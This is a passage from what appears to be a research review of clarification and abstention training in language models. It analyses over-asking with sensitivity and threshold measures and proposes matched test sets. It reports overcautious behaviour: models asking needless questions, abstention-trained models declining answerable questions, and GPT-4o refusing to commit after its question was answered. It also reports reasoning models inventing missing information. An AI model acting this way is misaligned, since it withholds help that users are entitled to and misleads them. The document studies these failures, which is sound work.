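| GPT-OSS-20B, instructions only | 90.4% | 41.8% | 27.5% | 1.51 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 48.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| Granite-4.0-micro, instructions only | 25.0% | 36.7% | 15.0% | −0.33 | 0.51 |
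| Granite-4.0-micro, trained without hard negatives | 97.1% | 64.6% | 2.5% | 1.52 | −1.14 |
| Granite-4.0-micro, trained on everything | 84.6% | 12.7% | 1.5% | 2.16 | 0.06 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4o have almost the same sensitivity, but GPT-5.6 Sol has a low threshold for asking and GPT-4o has a high one. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification on about half of the hard negatives and more than a quarter of the easy requests, so clarification fine-tuning can't be the only cause of over-asking. Its developers may have included some clarification examples in its general training, but it had no examples from this dataset to learn cues from.

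The models differ, though, in which clear requests they needlessly question. GPT-5.6 Sol asked too often about both easy and hard ones. Granite-4.0-micro, when trained without hard negatives, almost never questioned the easy ones but questioned most of the hard ones. A low threshold for asking could produce the GPT-5.6 Sol pattern, but the Granite pattern looks more like the result of a rule based on a request's appearance.

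Training also improved Granite's judgement. With instructions alone, it asked about hard negatives more often than about ambiguous requests, so its sensitivity (d′) was negative. Training raised its sensitivity to 1.52 even without hard negatives, and to 2.16 with them. Some of that gain may only reflect a small model's difficulty in following long instructions, which covered the format of the questions as well as when to ask them. Still, after training on the full training set, the three-billion-parameter model had higher sensitivity than every larger model that relied on instructions, which is some evidence that training teaches a usable skill.

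Instructions strongly affect models' threshold for asking. When Su and Cardie told models only to answer, the models almost never asked anything. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out data-science tasks, a permissive instruction led agents to ask often about ambiguous tasks, but also about fully specified ones. A conservative instruction sharply reduced the needless questions but often suppressed the useful ones too. A language model classified most of the needless questions as being about stylistic preferences, information already in the prompt or data, or guidance outside the task, and few as reasonable attempts to fill a gap.

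### When questions rise and false alarms don't

Training can also make a model ask much more often while adding few unnecessary questions on ordinary clear requests. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned two models on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial documents. They describe its ambiguity as naturally occurring. Before training, both models answered directly almost every time. Afterwards, Llama 3 8B asked for clarification on about 68% of the ambiguous turns and Qwen2.5-7B on about 71%. Accuracy on the clear turns fell by one percentage point for one model and two for the other.

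Asking more often at random couldn't produce this result. Even if the trained models questioned 10% of the clear turns, their d′ would be about 1.8. But the result doesn't show that training raised their sensitivity, because a model that never asks gives no behavioural evidence of how well it could judge. The training may have taught the models to recognise ambiguity, or it may have led them to act on a signal they already had.

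It also does not rule out surface cues, because Su and Healey do not separately score clear turns that look ambiguous, and ClariEdge shows how much can be missed without such a score. Even when the models correctly chose to ask about an ambiguous turn, Llama reached the right final answer only 28% of the time and Qwen only 18%. Su and Healey attribute much of the remaining difficulty to answering after clarification, although they note that a model may also ask about the wrong detail.

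*Scaling Intent Understanding* (Nandi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements on clear requests too. Its system sorts customers' messages by purpose and asks a question when a message could fit two purposes. Training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on clear voice-assistant commands from 88% to 97.6%. A separate score, which penalises both asking when the purpose is clear and guessing when it isn't, rose from 0.52 to 0.80. These results suggest that training a model to ask questions need not make it worse at handling clear requests. However, the researchers generated the ambiguous test messages by the same method as the training ones, so the model could be recognising surface cues that both sets share.

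They also deployed the trained model in the customer-care system at Walmart, where they work. It reduced misrouted conversations by 8% compared with the previous classifier, which could not ask questions. The comparison therefore shows that asking helped customers, but not that the model asked the right questions.

Like the ClarifyCoder test, *FinInteract* can't reveal over-asking, because its 173 financial questions are all ambiguous. Fine-tuning that taught a model about categories of ambiguity improved what it asked about, raising the share of its questions aimed at the right category from 25% to 69%. But asking more clarifying questions doesn't necessarily help, even when every request is ambiguous. GPT-5 answered 20.2% of the financial questions correctly when it could choose whether to ask, 1.5% when the researchers forced it through four rounds of clarification, and 95.4% when it was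 given the missing context.

### What abstention training suggests

Models trained to abstain provide more evidence of over-correction. A model should abstain when the answer is unavailable and ask a question when the user can supply the missing information, but both kinds of training reward it for withholding an answer in some cases and giving one in others.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this behaviour with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could look up pages from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. Those pages contained the answers to 700 questions, and the other 300 concerned features that appeared in the wiki later. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides, when the available pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond. The right response is to say that the information is missing. Denying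 that copper horse armour exists doesn't count, because the model can't know whether it does.

Thakur and colleagues compared three models fine-tuned to abstain with the models they were built from. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Failed searches can't explain most of the questions it skipped, because the search system returned the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

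Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions (H) and 56.4% of answerable ones (F), which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.08 and a criterion (c) of −0.70. The original model abstained on 35.7% of unanswerable questions, and it would have had the same sensitivity if it had attempted about 93% of the answerable ones. The large rise in correct abstention could therefore have occurred without any improvement in judgement.

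Thakur and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the three models with 40 configurations of other models. They plotted a frontier showing the highest rate of correct abstention among those configurations for any given rate of attempting answerable questions. Fine-tuning moved the three models along this frontier rather than beyond it. All three gained correct abstentions by declining questions that other models answered correctly. This includes Abstain-R1, whose reward penalises declining answerable questions, although its comparison also involved a change in prompt format.

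Excessive refusal after abstention training can have causes other than surface cues. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces it to two conflicts in the training data. First, some questions that the model represents similarly have opposite labels, so learning to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other. Second, the model keeps learning during training and becomes able to answer some questions labelled "I don't know".

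A conflict between similar examples could affect clarification too. A small model might barely distinguish "Marino's Friday 7.30", which calls for a question about party size, from "Marino's Friday 7.30, 4", which calls for a booking. Hard negatives add such pairs to the training data. In ClariEdge they still greatly reduced over-asking, but the conflict may explain why detected ambiguity fell from 97.1% to 84.6%.

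Dong and colleagues give another reason to check both sensitivity and threshold after training. The questions in their dataset are about whether a tool suits a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Training four models on the correct answers raised their accuracy on held-out questions by 17 to 24 percentage points. The models' sensitivity rose, and their thresholds moved close to neutral. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to outside benchmarks, where sensitivity rose in some models and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers changed it just as much.

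In another experiment, Dong and colleagues used activation steering to make a copy of each model more willing to act, then trained the original to imitate the copy. This moved the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity, and the shift carried over to all six outside benchmarks. On one of them, QuestBench, a model must decide whether it has enough information to solve a problem or needs to ask for more. The trained models became more willing to solve the problem, whether or not they had the information. The training questions concerned only physical tools, and broader data might teach judgement that generalises better.

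## Whether the behaviour carries over to natural and high-stakes requests

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a model's readiness to act carried over to new benchmarks more reliably than its judgement did. Clarification training poses a similar risk, because developers train the model on requests they constructed and then deploy it on requests users write.

### Three kinds of transfer

A test of transfer can change the topic, change how the ambiguity is created, or use ambiguity that nobody created on purpose. The table shows an example of each for an assistant trained on restaurant bookings from which details were deleted.

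| What the test changes | Example | Cues from training that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The same pipeline deletes details from requests for dental appointments | Nearly all of them |
| Construction | Writers compose complete requests that could fit either of two branches | Few, though the new method may leave cues of its own |
| Origin | Customers' own messages, in the proportions in which they arrive | Only those that happen to go with ambiguity in real use |

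He and colleagues' trained model scored about as well as before in banking and telecommunications, but these tests changed only the topic, so they are weak evidence of how the model would handle real users. A rule like "ask if the request is unusually short" works as well for dentists as for restaurants if the same pipeline damaged both sets of requests. It fails with real customers, because some write short, clear messages such as "Marino's Fri 7.30pm, 4 ppl", and others write three polite sentences without saying which branch they mean.

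Real requests also differ in how often a question is needed. Take the assistant that asks about 84% of ambiguous requests and 16% of clear ones. If half of all requests are ambiguous, 84% of its questions are useful. If one in ten is, the useful share is

0.1 × 0.84 / (0.1 × 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.16) ≈ 0.37

so nearly two thirds of its questions are needless, although its sensitivity hasn't changed at all.

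The mix of requests in a benchmark can differ greatly from the mix in real use. Lee and colleagues' figures imply that visibly damaged, ambiguous searches make up roughly 0.3% of their search log, compared with 32% of the questions in their QuireQA dataset. The 0.3% estimate leaves out anything their text patterns missed and all ambiguous searches that look normal.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) aim directly at transfer in *STYLE*, having observed that language models' strategies for when to ask clarifying questions do poorly in unfamiliar domains. They report that their method improved search performance by about 10% on average across four domains it had not seen. That gain is useful for a search engine, but it could come from better questions, better timing or more questions. Liang and colleagues' gains on outside benchmarks do hold across differently constructed data, but they concern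 declining to answer rather than asking for clarification.

### A trained method and its retest

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, offer a fuller test of a change of construction. They trained models on AmbigQA, whose questions began as Google searches, so the training data was not a set of degraded prompts. Their method, APA, replaces human labels with the model's own reaction to each question:

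1. The model responds to every question, and the researchers set aside those it already handles correctly.
2. The model rewrites each remaining question to be more specific. "How many pages in a brave new world?" becomes a question about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book.
3. The researchers compute the model's average entropy over the fragments of each version and subtract the second average from the first. If the difference exceeds a threshold, they treat the original as ambiguous, whatever the human label.
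4. The model trains on requests for clarification for those questions, and on answers to an equal number of questions from step 1.

The difference in step 3 is meant to measure how much the rewrite cleared up, but it can also come from wording. Suppose a clear question has six fragments with an average entropy of 4, and the rewrite adds four predictable fragments with an entropy of 1 each. The average drops to 2.8, so the question looks ambiguous.

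Kim and colleagues then tested APA on unfamiliar data. SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on place or time. For three other test sets, GPT-4o rewrote clear questions to make them ambiguous, and human annotators helped select the results. With Llama 2 13B, one version of APA detected ambiguity with F1 scores of 40.2 and 42.2 on the two parts of SituatedQA, and between 79.2 and 88.0 on the other three sets. In all five tests, it beat a model trained on the full set of 10,036 human-labelled questions, although it was trained on only about a third as many examples. This fits the view that models already have some usable ability to recognise ambiguity.

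The gap between 40 and 80 arises partly because F1 depends on what share of the questions are ambiguous. An untrained model that strongly tended to ask for clarification scored 33.1 and 36.7 on SituatedQA and between 65.3 and 73.4 on the blurred sets. But APA's lead over this model was still about twice as large on the blurred sets (13 to 15 points) as on SituatedQA (6 to 7), so artificial ambiguity seems easier to detect even for a method trained on natural questions.

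Two years later, Lee and colleagues retested APA to compare it with their own system. The first two columns of scores in the table are theirs, and the last two columns are estimates of how often APA labelled questions ambiguous.

| Base model | Test set | F1, ambiguous | F1, clear | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | QuireQA, factual questions | 52.2 | 20.9 | 98% | 88% |
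| Llama 2 7B | AmbigTriviaQA, blurred | 25.5 | 60.1 | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | QuireQA, factual questions | 50.9 | 64.1 | 65% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AmbigTriviaQA, blurred | 54.0 | 67.2 | 45% | 21% |

The estimates come from the model's F1 scores on ambiguous and clear questions, written as the fractions *F*ₐ and *F*ᵤ. Let *E* be the share of questions that the model misjudges. Its correct "ambiguous" labels then make up *E* × *F*ₐ / [2(1 − *F*ₐ)] of all questions, and its correct "clear" labels make up *E* × *F*ᵤ / [2(1 − *F*ᵤ)]. These two shares and *E* add up to 1, which lets us solve for all three. For Llama 2 on QuireQA, *E* is about 0.60.

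Converting the shares into rates also requires knowing what proportion of the questions are ambiguous. AmbigTriviaQA was built so that half of its questions are. For QuireQA's 218 factual test questions, the proportion is about a third, inferred from the F1 of 49.7 for a baseline that called every question ambiguous. All the rates are approximate because the published scores are averages over three runs.

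Llama 2 went from flagging nearly every question to flagging about one in five, and on the blurred questions it flagged clear ones slightly more often than ambiguous ones. Qwen was steadier, but its sensitivity was only about 0.5 on QuireQA and 0.7 on AmbigTriviaQA. APA's scores therefore changed mainly because of how readily the models flagged questions, and the models were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones throughout.

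Lee and colleagues got an F1 of 25.5 on AmbigTriviaQA, far below the roughly 76 that Kim and colleagues reported with the same Llama model. But the retest wasn't an exact replication, because Lee and colleagues rebuilt the dataset and wrote their own implementation of APA. They describe APA as relying on how much the model's answers vary, whereas the original measures the entropy of the question. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own system than a competitor's. The scores on clear questions aren't comparable, because Kim and colleagues additionally required a correct answer. The retest is a good reason not to rely on APA's original transfer scores, but it doesn't show what caused the drop.

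By the same calculation, Lee and colleagues' own system, ARCHIVE, judged about 79% of the QuireQA questions correctly with either base model. Its accuracy fell to 64% with Llama 2 and 75% with Qwen on AmbigTriviaQA. A stronger base model may help with unfamiliar questions by generating better candidate answers for ARCHIVE to compare.

### What benchmarks leave out of real requests

QuireQA includes real searches but leaves out some questions that a deployed assistant would receive. Lee and colleagues excluded questions that depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?", and questions whose answers change over time. The second rule removed 321 of the 2,000 questions they sampled from AmbigNQ, or 16%. These exclusions keep the labels stable, but an assistant can answer some of the excluded questions only by asking the user or checking the user's circumstances.

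A deployed assistant also must work with whatever its search returns. When Lee and colleagues replaced the hand-picked passages with automatically retrieved ones, ARCHIVE's F1 on clear questions fell from 87.6 to 77.5 with Llama 2, and from 88.4 to 80.5 with Qwen. With no passages, F1 was about 86 for both models. Poor search results can lead even a system that reasons about the answers to treat a clear question as ambiguous.

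Training on natural requests avoids the cues left by deliberately damaging requests, but it doesn't make it easy to decide whether to ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained and tested a model on real Google searches, and its decisions about whether to ask matched human labels barely more often than chance. Poor transfer therefore doesn't explain every failure on real requests.

### When people ask

People ignore a lot of ambiguity in conversation, so their behaviour may be an imperfect standard for when a model should ask. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues from a building game in Minecraft. An architect sees a target structure and describes it to a builder, who places the blocks. They combined two existing sets of annotations, one marking the players' questions and the other marking references that could point to more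 than one thing.

The dialogues contain 182 clarification questions and 218 requests for confirmation, but these rarely concern the 40 ambiguous references. Only one of the 24 ambiguous references to something said earlier was close to the subject of a later clarification question. Builders did not ask about any of the 16 ambiguous references to objects when they came up.

Often the builders had no reason to ask for clarification. When an architect says "yeah, that's fine", the builder does the same thing next whatever "that" refers to, so the remark is linguistically ambiguous but isn't an ambiguous request. In other cases, guessing led to mistakes. When one architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one", the builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work.

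Builders asked about the task, for example which way a row should run, or "what color blocks?" when the architect hadn't said. Some tried to anticipate instructions, asking questions like "both sides or just this one?" Builders also acted first and checked afterwards ("like that?").

Madge and colleagues gave several language models the same conversations up to the relevant point. The models never acted first and then checked, as the builders tended to do. On the 16 ambiguous references to objects, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question five times and the other models between zero and three times. Madge and colleagues conclude that models ask more than people do about ambiguous references and less about the task.

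The contrast is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. One person judged which questions were relevant, and the builder's prompt required the models to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, a requirement human builders didn't have. The researchers also tested the models only where a person had asked something or an annotator had marked an ambiguity, so the results don't measure how often a model would ask about an ordinary instruction.

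Still, the human pattern is a problem for clarification data, because a pipeline that replaces a noun with "it" and labels the result "ask" teaches a model to ask where builders usually carried on. Copying the builders wouldn't be safe everywhere either. They could safely guess because a misplaced block is easy to move, but a wrong dose of medicine can't be undone once a patient has taken it.

### Requests that look complete

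*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question that calls for caution, in which a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg/kg of prednisone and asks how much to give the dog. Nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight, because "mg/kg" means milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Someone unfamiliar with the notation would see nothing missing, since the question is fluent and names the drug, the dose and the patient.

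Many expert requests are like this. A rule of medicine, law or accounting makes the missing fact necessary, but the sentence reads as complete without it. A model that has learned to look for short questions and missing nouns would find no cue to ask. A checklist helps only if it comes from the right field, and one learned from restaurant bookings won't include body weight.

*FinInteract* has similar examples from company accounts. Workday's operating income grew by 126.8% under standard US accounting rules, but by 26% on the company's adjusted measure. The question "What was Workday's operating income growth rate?" therefore has two answers, one almost five times the other, and nothing in its wording indicates this. In one check, five annotators saw such questions with a passage from the filing and recorded the answer they would treat as correct. They reported noticing a second defensible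 answer less than 8% of the time. Annotators like these would label many ambiguous questions as clear, so the problem also affects how researchers make training data.

### What general models do with them

Kirichenko and colleagues evaluated 20 language models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They count a response as abstention if it asks for clarification, expresses uncertainty, adds a caveat or points out what can't be answered. Their main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should.

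On MediQ, a set of medical questions, recall was near zero. The definition was broad enough to count a caveat, so the models hardly ever added even that. Recall was nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer. Larger Llama models did little better overall than smaller ones.

These were general models with no special clarification training, so the result shows how hard the target is, not that such training fails to transfer. The models are also old by now (the strongest included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and newer ones may do better.

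The experiments on reasoning are probably of more lasting interest. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average after this training, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, where such training is supposed to help. When they let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more answerable problems but didn't abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less often.

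The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, and in some cases it invented the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause, since it favours confident, correct answers and gives no credit for recognising that a problem has no answer. Their results for Tülu, whose developers released a copy after every stage of training, fit this explanation. Tülu abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. On questions with missing context, abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data had few such questions.

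Madge and colleagues found that reasoning made models ask more questions. In their test, Llama 2 13B asked 276, rising to 303 when told to think step by step and 327 when also shown a worked example. But the worked example ends with the conclusion that the model must ask a question. Prompting a model to reason about what is unclear also differs greatly from training it to reach correct answers, so the two findings needn't conflict.

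AbstentionBench scores for clarification-trained models would need careful interpretation. In three of its datasets, the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting all the context before the final question. A fourth consists of altered mathematics problems. A model that had only learned to notice when text had been removed or altered could do well on these four datasets and still fail on MediQ, and an average over all 20 datasets would hide that gap.

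### Asking without resolving

*FinInteract* tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, as agents that could search a filing and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions before answering. Qwen3.5-35B was the most accurate on the full set of 173 questions, at 28.9%. In a trial on 50 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 44%. Only five of the 16 models were more accurate when they could ask the user than when they could only search.

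The OpenAI models GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini each asked at least one question in 96% or more of cases, and usually mentioned the right type of ambiguity, so failure to ask wasn't their main obstacle. But the right type was the central concern of the first question in only 6% of cases for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-4o. A model can ask a broad question that mentions a period, a measure and a part of the company without having worked out which of them matters.

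GPT-4o also had trouble using the replies. In 87% of its errors, it refused to commit to an answer, often requesting details after the simulated user had responded. GPT-5-mini asked questions almost constantly and never gave a correct answer.

A high rate of asking is also weak evidence that a model noticed an ambiguity. GPT-5-mini asked in 96% of cases in the financial setup, but when the same researchers gave it 200 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and permission to ask for clarification, it did so less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o did so for about 2.5% of them. Several things could explain the difference, since the financial setup lists asking among the agent's possible actions and the AmbigQA questions come from a different field. But whether GPT-5-mini asks evidently depends on much more than ambiguity.

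The low accuracy is harder to interpret, because people did badly too. Two financially literate annotators attempted 50 of the questions. They had a passage containing both candidate figures and could ask one yes-or-no question, which the experimenter answered truthfully. They got 30% right, whereas choosing between the two figures at random would get about 50%.

People scored below chance because they favoured the reading that the benchmark treats as wrong, and the selection of questions may have encouraged this. For each candidate question, a verifier model made ten attempts without the clarifying context, and the researchers discarded the question if at least two attempts produced the intended answer and reading. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability *q*. The question then survives with probability

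(1 − *q*)¹⁰ + 10*q*(1 − *q*)⁹

This is about 1% at *q* = 0.5 and about 74% at *q* = 0.1. Some attempts will have failed because the verifier didn't know the figure, but the filter still favours questions whose intended reading is unexpected. A question with two equally likely readings, where asking for clarification is most obviously worthwhile, would rarely pass the filter if the verifier knew both figures.

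Some of the questions may not need clarification. Many analysts asked for Meta's operating income would give the total for the whole company, $46.75 billion. The benchmark treats that total as the intended answer, but treats the $62.87 billion earned by one segment as the default reading. No model asked about a third type of ambiguity, the accounting policy behind a revenue figure. Only nine questions are of that type, and the paper's own audit found that in most of them neither figure was the total a non-expert would assume.

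*FinInteract* also looks for ambiguity in the activations of four open Qwen models. One analysis compares a question on its own with the same question followed by the context that resolves it. The second version is always longer, so the difference could reflect the extra text. The researchers also trained a probe for types of ambiguity on the two larger models. It separates questions that don't specify which part of the company they refer to from questions that don't specify how the measure is defined. The researchers did not use it to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, which an assistant has to do.

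### Trained models on expert material

*FinInteract*'s experiment on clarification training itself is much smaller. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on demonstrations that take account of the type of ambiguity, then tested it on 51 held-out questions. After training, it asked for clarification on 100% of them, up from 55%. Its clarifying questions also became better aimed, so it learned more than a habit of asking. But the test questions came from the same pipeline as the training data, and all of them were ambiguous.

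Su and Healey's fine-tuned models did well on ordinary clear questions about financial documents, but their training and test conversations came from the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on health conversations from HealthBench, which did not come from the deletion pipeline. Reward training raised the score, which suggests that something useful carried over, while imitation lowered it. But HealthBench scores the whole response, so the result can't show whether the model noticed the kind of missing information that a doctor would.

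## Tests that separate tracking ambiguity from matching cues

Outside benchmarks can't settle what a clarification model has learned if ambiguity and wording change together in them. A better test changes one and holds the other fixed. The idea goes back to *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). A contrast set is a small group of test items that people have edited by hand to look nearly alike but usually have different right answers. A model that has learned the task should change its answer when the right answer changes.

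### What the cues can score alone

Before testing a trained model, a team should measure how well crude rules do on the same data. It can train several small classifiers on the clarification data to predict "ask" or "answer", one using only the number of words, another only the words and word pairs, and another only each example's source. A clarification model has to beat the best of their scores on the usual held-out test, just as a probe has to beat a word-based baseline.

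Missing information can also go with short requests in training data but with long ones in real use. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, grouped 16,447 opening messages from people seeking advice from chatbots by how the requests were written. The messages in one group were long but contained little usable information. One user, for example, described a hospital and its chief doctor at length before hinting at the advice they wanted. Word count alone identified this group with an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. A model that had learned from degraded prompts to ask for clarification when requests are short would tend not to ask these users.

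A model can score above the cue-only baseline by using a cue that the baseline omits, and a model that only matches the baseline may have reached that score without using the same cues.

### Four versions of one request

The team next varies length and ambiguity independently. Suppose Marino's has one branch on Station Road and another by the harbour. The assistant can look up both, and nothing in the conversation favours either. The team writes four versions of the same booking.

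| | Clear | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Short | "Marino's, Station Road, Fri 7.30pm, 4 ppl" | "Marino's, Priya's birthday, Fri 7.30pm, 4 ppl" |
| Long | "Hello, could you please book us a table for four people at Marino's on Station Road this Friday evening at 7.30?" | "Hello, could you please book us a table for four people at Marino's for Priya's birthday this Friday evening at 7.30?" |

Both short messages have seven words and both long ones have 21. Tests built from degraded prompts mostly lack short clear messages and long ambiguous ones, the two kinds that a word-counting rule misclassifies.

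A model could still learn that requests containing a street name are clear, so the set should include some towns where both branches are on Station Road. The team should also run its crude classifiers on the finished set. If the classifier that is given only words still beats chance, the messages contain a cue that the writers missed.

Existing data can supply some of the material. The ambiguous AmbigQA questions that Su and Cardie used come with 2,460 more specific rewrites, about four per question. But a rewrite that adds a detail is usually longer than the original, so the team itself would have to write many of the short, clear versions and the long, ambiguous ones.

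*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) requires a clear rewrite to have a single answer and keep the original meaning. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" is ambiguous because there are several adaptations. Adding "the 1967 animated film" satisfies both conditions. Asking who voiced Mowgli in that film also has a single answer, but it changes the original meaning by asking about a different character.

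People then need to check the labels. For *AmbiSteer* (2026), researchers inspected 1,928 questions about images from a dataset of questions meant to be ambiguous. They judged 51.6% ambiguous, 32.8% unambiguous, and the rest uncertain or of poor quality. Checkers also need the relevant facts, such as the list of branches, because the annotators in *FinInteract* rarely noticed a second answer when they saw only the question and a passage.

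*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarification over several turns, uses two filters worth copying. It drops questions where one interpretation overwhelmingly dominates and questions where clarification wouldn't change the answer. It also drops questions whose ambiguity doesn't show in the wording, but a test of surface cues should keep those, because the second Marino's is that kind of case.

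### The same message after different conversations

Even the matched messages differ by a few words. A context-swap pair avoids this by keeping the final message identical and changing only what came before it. Take a town with one Marino's and one restaurant called the Anchor, where the user writes "Book it for four on Friday at 7.30pm." The user's previous message is one of these:

- "We looked at Marino's and the Anchor, and the Anchor was full."
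- "We looked at Marino's and the Anchor, and the menus looked good."

"It" means Marino's after the first message but could mean either restaurant after the second. Both messages have twelve words and name both restaurants, so a model can't use length or the number of restaurants named to tell which conversation needs a question. A rule based only on the final message makes the same decision in both conversations, so it gets one wrong. To stop "full" from becoming a cue, other pairs could mention that the car park was full.

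Test designers need to choose the text before the request as carefully as the request itself. The damaged passages that Vashurin and colleagues used are always shorter than the originals, so a model could do well on such pairs by responding to passage length. Suitable natural pairs can also be hard to find. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping data, for example, has almost none.

Success on these pairs would show that a model uses the conversation to work out what "it" means, but not that the model would discover a second Marino's nobody had mentioned, since that takes knowledge or a search.

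### Two effects and a paired score

Let A be the share of requests in a category that the model asks about. The cue effect is the change in asking when only the form changes, here from long to short:

cue effect = ½ × {[A(short, clear) − A(long, clear)] + [A(short, ambiguous) − A(long, ambiguous)]}

The ambiguity effect is the change in asking when the number of plausible readings changes and the length doesn't:

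ambiguity effect = ½ × {[A(short, ambiguous) − A(short, clear)] + [A(long, ambiguous) − A(long, clear)]}

Paired accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the model asks about the ambiguous request and acts on the clear one. A model that always asks scores 0%, as does any rule based on length alone. Tossing a coin for each request scores 25%.

The next table applies these measures to two invented models. The paired accuracy figures assume that a model's decisions on the two members of a pair are independent.

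| | Invented cue-follower | Invented tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Asks: short, clear | 90% | 10% |
| Asks: short, ambiguous | 95% | 90% |
| Asks: long, clear | 5% | 5% |
| Asks: long, ambiguous | 10% | 85% |
| Cue effect | 85 points | 5 points |
| Ambiguity effect | 5 points | 80 points |
| Paired accuracy | about 10% | about 81% |
| Accuracy on short ambiguous and long clear requests only | 95% | 92.5% |

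On the kind of test that degraded prompts produce, in the last row, the cue-follower wins.

The team should publish the four asking rates along with the averages. If a model asks about 90% of short ambiguous requests and 5% of each of the other three kinds, the cue effect and the ambiguity effect are both 42.5 points. These averages suggest that the model responds equally to ambiguity and to the cue, but the four rates show that it detects ambiguity only in short requests.

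Both effects are also close to zero for a model that rarely asks, even if it can detect ambiguity. With an open model, the team can measure the probability that the response begins with a question, which may change even when the model's decision whether to ask doesn't. With 200 requests and one pair per request, a paired accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a few dozen requests would be too few to compare similar models.

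### Whether the question fits the gap

These measures depend on what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents given underspecified tasks, counts only explicit requests to the user for information or permission that the task needs. A question counts even if the agent carries on without waiting for a reply. Private doubts, web searches and stopping without asking don't count. *It Depends* (2025) separates clarifying questions from refusals and from hedged answers such as "if you meant X". Without this distinction, a model that has only become more reluctant to answer could look like one that asks.

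*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) offers a way to check whether a model's question addresses the missing information. Each of its 419 programming tasks has a small amount of information deleted, and annotators wrote one key question and its answer for every gap. In the booking set, the key question is which branch the user means. If the model asks how many people are coming when the message already says four, it has detected that a question is needed but not what is missing.

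Deciding whether a question matches the key question takes judgement. *MIRA-Math* (2026) limits this problem by having a program generate mathematics problems and record exactly which facts are missing. A second language model holds those facts and can respond to a request only by offering one or declining, but a language model still decides whether the request matches a fact. Scoring against a single key question can also penalise a sensible question that asks about the missing information in a different way.

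The last behavioural check is whether the model stops asking once it has the answer. Su and Healey used a simulated user that gives a prepared reply if the model's question matches the reference question, and otherwise replies "irrelevant". A prepared reply can't leak extra hints, which was a risk with the freer simulated users in Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiment.

For the booking, the prepared reply would be "Station Road", and any further question would be over-asking. The team should also try a reply that doesn't resolve the ambiguity, such as "It's for Priya's birthday", after which the model should ask again. A model that has only learned to ask once and then act would book after either reply.

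### Comparing requests of similar length

The team can control constructed requests, but can't use them to learn how a model treats the requests people actually write. Baek and colleagues' study is a useful example of how to test this. They compared the long, uninformative messages with a baseline group and with a third group of vague, first-person requests, such as one from a web developer with ten years' experience who asked how to improve their skills.

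The assistants asked for clarification in 6.7% of baseline conversations, 8.1% of the long, uninformative ones and 11.9% of the vague, first-person ones. After adjusting for topic, assistant, source and length, only the vague, first-person conversations had a rate clearly above the baseline, although the long messages drew more questions in one of the two largest sources. Baek and colleagues conclude that asking depends more on how a request presents its missing information than on how much is missing. General assistants produced these replies, so the result doesn't measure the effect of clarification training.

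To check whether length explained the differences between groups, the researchers split the messages into five length bands and compared the baseline and uninformative groups within each band. In the shortest band, 3 to 14 tokens, the assistants directly answered 72.6% of the baseline messages and 25.2% of the uninformative ones. The gap was between 30 and 48 percentage points in every band.

That analysis covers direct answers and doesn't report asking, so it can't show that asking is independent of length. Length also still varies within the bands, one of which runs from 96 to 309 fragments. The measure is also not very reliable. When two people checked a sample of replies from these groups, one found direct answers about equally common in both, at 92% and 93%, while the other found a fall from 100% to 43%.

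A team could apply the same comparison to a clarification model's real traffic, measuring whether the model asked a question and having people label which requests were ambiguous in context. The team would still be comparing different requests from different users, whose intentions the logs don't record. An unexpected difference would be a reason to write matched versions of those requests.

### Rewording without interpreting

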